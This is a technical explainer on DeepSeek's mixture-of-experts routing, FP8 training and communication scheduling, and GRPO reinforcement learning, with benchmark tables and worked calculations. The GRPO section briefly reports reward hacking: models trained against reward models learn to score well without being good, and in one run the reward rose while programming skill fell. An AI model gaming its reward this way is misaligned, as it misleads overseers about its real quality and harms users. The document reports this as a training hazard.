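The layer multiplies C's output for token 3 by the original score of 0.55, not 0.65. V3 also divides the original scores of a token's eight chosen experts by their sum. Balancing still has a drawback, since three of the four tokens end up with their second choice, but the method doesn't train the router to score its first choice lower.

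The update uses the previous batch because using the current text could let later tokens affect where earlier ones are routed, which would leak information about the words the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues show that this leak occurs in "expert choice" routing, where each expert selects its tokens from the whole text. When they made the experts select within short stretches of text, the loss fell by about 10%, a suspiciously large drop.

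### Does the bias method make better models?

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and one with 3 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Using biases instead of the balancing loss lowered perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by less than 1%, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. It improved balance much more. In the smaller model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more tokens than its fair share with the balancing loss and 4% more with biases.

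The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* repeats the comparison at larger sizes.

| | 15.7B, balancing loss | 15.7B, biases | 228.7B, balancing loss | 228.7B, biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (billion) | 1,330 | 1,330 | 578 | 578 |
| BBH | 37.3 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| MMLU | 51.0 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| HumanEval | 22.0 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K | 27.1 | 29.6 | 70.7 | 74.5 |

The biases gave better results on nine of ten measures in the small model and eight of ten in the large one.

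However, another experiment in the same report casts doubt on the explanation. The usual balancing penalty encourages an even load within each text, while the biases only even out the load over a whole batch. DeepSeek therefore also tried a penalty computed over the batch. In a 1-billion-weight model, the loss on unseen text was 2.258 with the usual penalty and 2.253 with either the biases or the batch-wide penalty. In a 3-billion-weight model, it was 2.085 with the usual penalty and 2.080 with either alternative. The gain apparently comes from letting a single text load the experts unevenly, which a batch-wide penalty also allows. V3 kept a very weak penalty within each text to prevent extreme imbalance.

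DeepSeek interprets this as allowing experts to specialize by subject, and its measurements show uneven expert loads on different kinds of text. Researchers dispute whether the experts specialize in any meaningful sense. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) cites two papers from the same year whose titles call specialization a "myth" and an "illusion". The first attributes routing to the geometry of the tokens' vectors, and the second finds a "standing committee" of experts that is used for every domain.

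### Why V3's cost per token flatters it

Zhao and colleagues report that training V3 takes 250 GFLOP (billion FLOP) per token, while training the dense Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448, almost ten times as much. The table also includes Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5 72B and some scores from DeepSeek's own tests of the three models before post-training. MATH tests models on competition problems, RACE-High on reading comprehension, and NaturalQuestions on factual questions.

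| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFLOP per training token | 250 | 394 | 2,448 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| MATH | 61.6 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| RACE-High | 51.3 | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| NaturalQuestions | 40.0 | 33.2 | 41.5 |

V3 beats Llama on most tests, but this doesn't show that MoE cuts the compute needed for training tenfold. Compute per token doesn't measure how much a model learns from each token, and the two models learned from different data. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in V3's training text, and V3's lead is largest in those subjects. Llama remains better at reading comprehension and slightly better at predicting general text. V3 also differs in other ways that affect quality, such as an extra training objective of predicting two tokens ahead.

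Qwen2.5 72B is also dense, and it beats Llama on MMLU and MATH with a sixth of the compute per token, so Llama used a lot of compute for its quality on these tests. V3 uses 37% less compute per token than Qwen.

The comparisons on identical data are a better guide to MoE's own contribution, and they give a factor of 2.5 to 3.5. V3 uses a smaller share of its weights than those models did, so its factor may well be higher. Still, a good part of the tenfold gap probably has other causes.

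### Memory, traffic and data

An MoE model saves arithmetic but not memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded. At one byte per weight, V3 takes up 671 GB, while a dense model with the same arithmetic per token would need about 37 GB. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out this limitation and proposes sharing experts between layers to reduce their number.

The share of experts that the chips must read depends on the number of users served at once. For one user, the chip reads only the experts that the current token needs. Zhao and colleagues say that a server costing about $10,000, with a single consumer graphics chip, can run V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second. With 100 users, the chips must read about 96% of the experts in each layer if the load is even, and each expert they read serves only about three tokens.

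To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H800 has to use each weight it reads for about 295 tokens. Each token uses only one in 32 routed experts, so this takes more than 9,000 simultaneous users. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text with V3 therefore had 320 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that each chip held one expert per layer, and that some chips held copies of the busiest experts, which DeepSeek updated about every ten minutes. Even then, an expert usually handled no more than 256 tokens at a time, and memory speed remained the limit. MoE therefore suits a very large service or a single user better than a company with a few hundred customers.

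The other main drawback of MoE is the communication it requires between chips, because a token's experts are usually on different ones. In V3's training, communication took about as long as computation, so DeepSeek found ways to do both at once. The need for so much communication made MoE an awkward choice for the H800, which has slow links between chips. If the export controls pushed DeepSeek toward MoE, they probably did so by limiting the number of chips it had, as with MLA.

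MoE models may also need more non-repeated training text than dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense and MoE models with up to 1 billion active weights and finds that MoE models overfit more when training repeats the same data.

### Sparsity in the models of 2026

Later models use an even smaller share of their weights for each token.

| Model | Release | Total weights (billion) | Active weights (billion) | Share active |
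|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | January 2024 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |

The figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are less certain than the rest because they come from an AI-written blog post, *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026). Labs have used sparsity mainly to build bigger models. The number of active weights has also gone up in the largest models, and arithmetic per token has kept rising.

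*DeepSeek-V4* keeps the small experts, the shared experts and the biases. It stores the routed experts' weights in 4 bits each, which takes half the memory of 8-bit weights. In its first few layers, where V3 had ordinary dense networks, V4 assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule, as in the Hash Layer model that Dai and colleagues tested.

Mistral did not face export controls. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained Large 4 in its own European data centres on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are two generations newer than the A100. Mistral still chose a design that uses about one in twenty weights per token, a slightly smaller share than V3 uses.

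## Eight-bit training and communication on restricted chips

A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic per token than a dense model, but its chips have to exchange more data. DeepSeek made both more efficient in training V3 by doing most of the arithmetic, and sending part of the data, in an 8-bit number format called FP8. It also scheduled the work so that chips could compute while data travelled between them.

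### What eight bits can represent

A chip stores a decimal number as a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a mantissa that holds its digits. FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. Both are much less precise than BF16, the 16-bit format usually used in training.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Rounding error in the normal range |
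|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 10³⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁰ | up to 0.4% |
| E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | up to 11% |
| E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | up to 6% |

Shorter numbers take up less memory and are faster to send. They also need less circuitry to multiply, because the circuitry grows with the square of the number of digits, as Lemieux and Overton explain in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). An H800 can do twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16.

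To fit a matrix into this narrow range, software multiplies its entries by a scale factor before rounding them and reverses the scaling after the calculation. The factor usually scales the largest entry to the format's largest value. A single outlier, an entry much larger than the rest, then pushes all the other entries toward zero.

Suppose the largest entry is 1,000 and the format is E4M3. The scale factor is 448/1,000, or 0.448, so an entry of 0.002 becomes about 0.0009, which rounds to zero because it is less than half of the format's smallest positive value. If the same entry shares its scale only with a small group of numbers, the largest of which is 0.01, the factor is 44,800 and the entry becomes 89.6. That rounds to 88, and reversing the scaling gives 0.00196, an error of 2%.

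### Eight-bit training before DeepSeek

Lemieux and Overton date the first successes with 8-bit training to about 2019. In June 2022, Noune, Jones and colleagues at the British chip company Graphcore reported in *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* that well-chosen formats sped up training without making image and language models less accurate.

In September 2022, a month before the first US chip rule, engineers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel defined the eight-bit formats E4M3 and E5M2 in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022). They recommended E4M3 for weights and activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer), and E5M2 for gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights and vary more in size.

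Micikevicius and colleagues compared 16-bit and FP8 training on GPT-style models with up to 175 billion weights. At 22 billion weights, perplexity was 7.21 with 16-bit numbers and 7.24 with FP8. They consider such differences noise, but FP8 was slightly worse at all five model sizes, so it probably did reduce quality slightly. They also only simulated FP8, by rounding the inputs to 8-bit values and doing the arithmetic in a 16-bit format, so the experiments could not reveal problems with how real chips add up 8-bit products.

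Much of the training process did not use FP8. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) notes that both 2022 proposals used FP8 only for matrix multiplications, and calls wider use an open question. Microsoft's *FP8-LM* (2023) names the format's limited range and precision as the main obstacles for large models. Nvidia's software supported FP8 training by then, but Zhao and colleagues say no large open-weight model had used it before V3.

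### DeepSeek's recipe

V3 uses FP8 for all three of the large matrix multiplications needed to train a layer. One computes the layer's output, another the gradients for its weights, and the third the gradients passed back to the previous layer.

DeepSeek limited the effect of outliers by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. Each group in a token's vector has 128 numbers, so V3's vectors of 7,168 numbers have 56 scales, and an outlier can affect at most 127 other numbers. Each 128 × 128 block of weights also shares a scale. Numbers in a small group tend to be closer in size, so DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 format for gradients as well.

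The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes another departure from FP8-LM and Nvidia's software, which estimated the scale of a whole matrix from its largest values in earlier training steps. DeepSeek computes each scale from the numbers it is about to round, so the scale accounts for any sudden outlier.

The next problem was addition. Every entry of an output matrix is a sum of thousands of products, and the H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits of the running total. Small products disappear when the total is large. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. V3 therefore takes the partial sum out of the matrix units after every 128 products and adds it to a 32-bit total in the chip's general-purpose cores:

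y = Σ_g a_g · b_g · (Σ x_k · w_k, over the 128 products in group g)

Here x_k and w_k are the 8-bit activations and weights, and a_g and b_g reverse their scaling. The matrix units compute the inner sum, and the outer sum is kept in 32 bits. Because the groups also have 128 numbers, the cores can apply the scales and add up the partial sums in one step. While one set of threads does this, another keeps the matrix units busy.

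DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts in 16 or 32 bits: the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, the routers, the normalization steps and the attention calculation itself. It also kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights. In the FP8 format E4M3, the next value above 1 is 1.125, so if a weight of 1 were stored only in that format, rounding would erase an adjustment of 0.001, however often training repeated it.

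FP8 also saves memory. Each layer's inputs have to stay in memory until training computes the gradients, and V3 stores most of these inputs in 8 bits. Attention outputs proved more sensitive to reduced precision, so DeepSeek gave them a custom 12-bit format.

### How close FP8 came to 16-bit training

DeepSeek trained a model with about 16 billion weights on 1.33 trillion tokens and another with about 230 billion weights on 0.9 trillion, each once in FP8 and once in BF16. The relative difference in loss between the two formats stayed below 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training.

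This is good evidence that FP8 does little harm to a model's quality, but it does not rule out a small drop. DeepSeek's biases for balancing experts lowered the loss by only about 0.2% in a small test model, and FP8 could have cancelled out a gain of that size. The comparison also covers only loss, not test scores, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as either test model. FP8 did not make V3's training unstable, since DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved state, but nobody trained a BF16 version of V3 that could reveal a small drop in quality.

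Two of the multiplications need the numbers grouped in different directions, one along a token's vector and the other across tokens, so the groups of 128 have to be re-formed. Square blocks would avoid this regrouping, but when DeepSeek used them for the gradients that pass from layer to layer, a 16-billion-weight model diverged (its loss stopped falling and rose sharply) in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that gradients differ too much between tokens for 128 tokens to share a scale. The small groups therefore seem to be essential, at least for gradients.

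V4's training was less smooth than V3's. *DeepSeek-V4* reports repeated jumps in the loss, which DeepSeek traced to outliers in the expert layers. Routing seems to have made the outliers worse. DeepSeek limited the size of certain activations, and when the loss jumped, it temporarily used a slightly older version of the weights to choose experts. It doesn't attribute the jumps to FP8.

It is unclear how much time FP8 saved, because DeepSeek has not published a training speed for V3 in BF16. Zhao and colleagues measured about 385 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip. That is 39% of the H800's peak speed in BF16 but only about a fifth of its FP8 peak, which is twice as high, so much of the speed FP8 offers in theory went unused.

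### Why experts create traffic

During training, DeepSeek spread the 256 routed experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, four experts to a chip. A token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and the results have to come back.

V3 sends the vectors in FP8, at one byte per number, and returns the results in BF16, at two bytes, because the results need more precision. The round trip therefore takes three bytes per number instead of the four it would take in BF16 alone. If every expert received a separate copy, each token would cause 172 kilobytes of traffic per layer, or about 10 megabytes over V3's 58 expert layers. Computing the gradients would cause the same amount again. At the 273 billion tokens per day that V3's cluster processed, each chip would have had to send an average of about 31 GB/s. A chip's network card can send about 40 GB/s in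 practice, so the network would have had little spare capacity.

DeepSeek reduced this traffic by sending a token only once to each server, even if several of the token's experts are there. The token's vector crosses the network to one chip, which passes it on to the others over NVLink, the faster connection inside the server. On the way back, the server adds up its experts' results and returns a single vector.

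DeepSeek also allowed each token to reach at most four of the eight servers. For each server, the router adds up the token's two highest expert scores. It picks the four servers with the highest sums and then the eight highest-scoring experts within them. Zhao and colleagues call this node-limited routing and compare its traffic with the worst case, in which the eight experts are on eight different servers. But eight experts picked at random would usually be on about five servers, so the cap removes roughly a quarter of the remaining traffic.

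The drawback is that a token sometimes cannot use one of its best experts. Zhao and colleagues say they checked how the routing affected accuracy, but published no figures. V4 has no such cap.

### Computing while data travel

DeepSeek hid most of the remaining communication with a training schedule called DualPipe.

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips and split each batch of text into small portions. Each portion passed forward through the stages to produce predictions, then backward to produce gradients. This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, leaves some chips idle at the start of a batch, before the first portions reach the later stages, and again at the end.

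DualPipe feeds portions into the pipeline from both ends, so a chip usually has one portion in its forward pass and another in its backward pass. Neither depends on the other, so the chip can compute gradients for the second while the first portion's tokens travel to their experts. The schedule also postpones computing the gradients for the weights, which no other stage needs, until the chip would otherwise be idle.

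The table compares the idle time per batch under DualPipe and two older schedules. P is the number of stages, F and B are the times for one portion's forward and backward pass, W is the part of B spent on weight gradients, and FB is the time for an overlapping forward and backward pass. In the example, computation takes one unit of time in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one of them for weight gradients. Sending data takes one unit in each pass.

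| Schedule | Idle time | Example with 16 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B, a common older schedule | (P − 1)(F + B) | 15 × (2 + 3) = 75 |
| ZB1P, which also postpones weight gradients | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 × (2 + 3 − 2) = 45 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W) | 7 × (3 + 3 − 3) = 21 |

The overlap saves even more time outside the idle periods, where it cuts each portion from five units to three. In V3's training, chips were idle in this way for about 2 of the 20 seconds each step took. DualPipe requires two copies of the weights, but this takes little extra memory per chip because the experts are spread over so many chips.

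Data transfers need processing power. An H800 has 132 processor units, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them to forward tokens between the two kinds of link, add up results and arrange data in memory. It wrote parts of this code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, so that it would interfere less with the other units. The matrix units in those 20 processors are idle during this work, which reduces the chip's arithmetic speed by up to 15%.

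### Which measures answer the H800's slower links

Zhao and colleagues present DualPipe and node-limited routing as adaptations to the H800. But both mainly address the network bottleneck between servers, while the H800's limitation was slower NVLink inside each server. A cluster of H100s with the same network cards would have had the same bottleneck.

A full-speed NVLink would have done little to speed up traffic between experts, because the network cards limited that traffic. Each card delivers at most 50 GB/s. With about two chosen experts per server, NVLink has to pass on roughly 100 GB/s, and the H800's reduced version can carry 160 GB/s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each token could have used 13 experts instead of 8 without adding communication overhead.

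Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's limited NVLink made it inefficient. Tensor parallelism, which many labs use, splits individual matrices among the chips of a server. It reduces the memory each chip needs, but the chips have to exchange partial results in every layer.

DeepSeek then had to save memory in other ways. It discarded some intermediate results, including the keys and values that MLA reconstructs from its compressed vectors, and recomputed them when needed. It also kept a running average of the weights, which it used to monitor progress, in the servers' ordinary memory. These measures and the absence of tensor parallelism are the clearest signs of the NVLink restriction in V3's training. The restriction may not have been the only reason to avoid tensor parallelism, because V3's experts are small and splitting them further would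 have left each chip with multiplications too small to run efficiently.

### What DeepSeek wants from chip makers

Most of the shortcomings DeepSeek lists affect all Hopper chips, including the unrestricted H100. DeepSeek asks for matrix units that add with more precision and can apply a scale to each small group of values, which would end the constant movement of partial sums. It also wants chips to convert numbers to FP8 while loading them. Currently, the H800 reads 128 BF16 values from memory, writes them back as FP8 and reads them again for multiplication.

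For communication, DeepSeek proposes a separate processor that would take over the work of the 20 reserved units and treat NVLink and the network as one system. It also wants hardware that compresses data in transit. Zhao and colleagues tested a format that stores the logarithms of numbers, and in models of about 7 billion weights its 8-bit version was more accurate than either kind of FP8. DeepSeek did not use the format because the H800 computes logarithms and exponentials so slowly that conversion would have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication.

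Slow links between servers also limit how quickly a trained model can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 50 GB/s network cards, V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user, even if computation took no extra time. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 newer chips at 900 GB/s each, which would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. For response speed, losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips matters far more than the H800's slower NVLink.

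DeepSeek has reduced its dependence on fast links between chips. V4 divides the experts into small groups and starts computing on one group as soon as its data arrive, while data for the others are still in transit. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this overlap makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips. V4-Pro also uses six routed experts per token instead of eight and makes each one wider, so the chips do 50% more arithmetic for every byte they send.

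### From eight bits to four

Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, can apply scales to small groups of numbers in hardware and multiply 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number in Nvidia's NVFP4 format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit scale.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-weight model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens had almost the same loss as an FP8 version. In the later *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues from Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat tested several recipes on up to a trillion tokens. The best recipe still produced a final loss up to 1.2% higher than BF16 in a dense model and up to 0.81% higher in a mixture-of-experts model. These gaps are three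 to five times the limit DeepSeek reported for FP8, although the models and data differ.

Their recipe also kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. The dense model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when all its layers were in 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues warn against short tests, because weaker recipes often looked better at first and the ranking of recipes settled only well after 150 billion tokens. DeepSeek's comparisons of FP8 with BF16 ran far beyond that point.

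The speed gain can also be modest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training was about 20% faster with NVFP4 than with BF16. The recipe stored the weights in 16 bits and the data for updating them in 32 bits. The developers switched to BF16 for the last quarter of training.

DeepSeek introduced 4-bit numbers for V4's routed experts only after pre-training, in a stage that adapts the model to the coarser weights. The software rounds the 32-bit master weights to 4 bits, converts them to FP8 and computes with the FP8 values. The conversion to FP8 loses no information, because FP8 has two more exponent bits than the 4-bit format and can absorb the differences between the 4-bit groups' scales. DeepSeek could therefore keep its FP8 training software unchanged.

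When V4 generates text, it reads the 4-bit weights directly, which halves the time needed to load them. The arithmetic is no faster, because existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number at the same peak speed as they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

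## GRPO: reinforcement learning without a second network

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pre-trained V3. The usual method trains a second network alongside the language model to predict how well each answer will score. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces those predictions with the average score of several answers to the same question.

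### Questions with checkable answers

The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known one. The solution earns a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely. No human has to write a worked solution, and the model can use any reasoning that leads to the right answer.

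*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. For the programming problems, a program runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

A lab can also train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers. DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning tasks because, over long training, the model being trained tends to learn to give answers that score well without being good, and because retraining the reward model takes compute. It used reward models for open-ended tasks such as writing. In one such run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems, so DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage.

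### PPO and its value network

A correct answer is informative only relative to the model's usual performance. If the model already solves a question nine times out of ten, another success adds little information. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, uses a value network to predict the final reward at every token, based on the answer so far. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, the value network is typically about as large as the language model.

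It is also hard to train, since the only reward usually comes at the end of the answer. Long reasoning makes this worse, because the model may later reject what it wrote at first, so the beginning of an answer is a poor guide to its outcome.

### How GRPO works

For each question, the model generates a group of G answers, and a program or a reward model gives them rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of answer *i* is

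A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. For each token *t*, the software also computes a ratio ρ_i,t, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. Training adjusts the weights to increase

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min(ρ_i,t · A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_i,t ]

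averaged over many questions. Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer *i*.

The clip function, which GRPO takes from PPO, keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Labs often split one batch of answers across several updates, and clipping keeps the later updates from relying too heavily on answers generated with outdated weights.

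The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the language model:

D = x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability in the reference model divided by its current probability

D is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model generates eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely, with each wrong answer weighted about a third as heavily as a correct one.

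If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. All-wrong groups are common for hard questions. When the model has a 10% chance of solving a question, 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of sixteen contain no correct answer.

### DeepSeekMath's gains

DeepSeek first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that it had already trained on worked solutions. The model generated 64 answers to each question, a reward model scored them, and DeepSeek updated the mathematics model once per batch. The roughly 144,000 questions came from training data related to GSM8K and MATH.

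| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (school mathematics in Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Scores on the two Chinese tests also improved, although GRPO had used no training questions from Chinese tests. When DeepSeek generated many answers per question, the majority answer was correct more often than before GRPO, but the chance that at least one answer was correct did not rise. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already find.

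DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default for λ, a setting that controls how much it relies on the value network's predictions. With λ = 1, PPO did almost as well as GRPO. At that setting, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value network's prediction. GRPO's calculation is similar, but it uses the group average in place of the prediction. GRPO's benefit is therefore mostly that it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning.

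### R1-Zero's rise on AIME

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO on V3's base model, without first training it on examples of good answers. Each of the 10,400 steps used 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. On the 30 questions from 2024, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The ordinary post-trained V3 scored 39.2%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%.

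According to the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek generated 64 answers to each test question, of up to 32,768 tokens each, and averaged their accuracy. It used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely ones. Taking the most common answer to each question raised the score to 86.7%. This vote also used 64 answers according to the supplement, but 16 according to a figure in the main paper.

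The 2024 contest took place before V3's training data cutoff in July of that year. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. Leaked questions could have inflated the scores somewhat, but they would not easily explain the rise, since the base model was trained on the same texts and scored 15.6%.

Some of R1-Zero's abilities were already present in V3's base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) reports that the base model, when given 500 MATH questions, sometimes stopped to check or reconsider its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. V3's pre-training data also included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

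R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning and added a reward for keeping to one language. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so these changes mostly made it more useful in other ways.

### What GRPO saves, and what it doesn't

GRPO's clearest saving is memory. Training V3 took about 12 bytes per weight to store the master weights, the gradients and two running averages used in updates. At that rate, a value network of V3's size would need about 8 terabytes, the combined memory of 100 of the 512 H800s on which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

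*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says that PPO's value network doubles memory and compute. A rough count of the compute comes close to that. For each token and active weight, generating an answer takes 2 FLOP, running the reference model takes 2 and updating the language model takes 6. A value network of the same size adds 2 for its predictions and 6 for its training, which raises the total from 10 to 18.

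But FLOP counts understate how long generation takes, because memory speed limits it, as it does all inference. The update takes much less time per FLOP because the text already exists, as in pre-training.

A value network would have made R1-Zero's training run only about 10 to 30% longer, by a rough estimate from DeepSeek's figures. The estimate assumes that the run's roughly 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens. If the updates ran as fast as V3's pre-training, they took roughly 10,000 of the 101,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for the run. Even at half that speed, generating the answers and waiting for the longest ones probably took most of the time.

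DeepSeek had to speed up generation by other means. V3 can predict two tokens ahead, so DeepSeek used the extra prediction as a draft for the model to check, which shortened the wait for the longest answers. It also ran the programs that check answers while the chips were doing other work.

GRPO saves memory and arithmetic, which helps any lab with few chips, and DeepSeek recommends it especially for large models and limited resources. But it doesn't address the H800's slow links. Value networks are also hard to train, which is a reason to drop them even with unlimited chips. Cohere, a Canadian company that could buy Nvidia's best chips, published a similar method without a value network in the same month as *DeepSeekMath*.

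Without a value network, all tokens in an answer get the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces any mistakes the model made and corrected along the way. *DeepSeekMath* found that separate rewards for each reasoning step worked better than one reward at the end, but these require a reward model that can score each step.

### Long wrong answers and the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, identified two biases in GRPO's formula. The first comes from dividing by the length of the answer. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets the same total penalty as one of 1,000, so each of its tokens gets a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short correct answers over long ones.

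Liu and colleagues suggest that this bias may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, which DeepSeek presents as a sign of better reasoning. Longer answers did seem to help, though, since both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in several popular PPO programs, so the bias is not unique to GRPO.

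The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers in a group get the same reward. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight with and without this division.

| Correct answers | Correct, GRPO | Wrong, GRPO | Correct, no division | Wrong, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
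| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight A100s. This shows that the method works on a small budget, but not how much the fix contributed to the score.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that GRPO gives larger advantages to very easy and very hard questions than to evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rare answers in a group. The absolute values of all eight advantages add up to 8.0 for an evenly split group and 5.3 for a group with one correct answer, so the evenly split group still has the most weight. Without the division by the standard deviation, the totals are 4.0 and 1.75, so Dr. GRPO concentrates more on questions of medium difficulty than GRPO does.

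Whether the division is a flaw depends on what the lab wants. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the success rate *p*, while GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO, an improvement from 1% to 2% therefore counts several times as much as one from 50% to 51%. A lab that wants progress on its hardest questions might prefer this weighting.

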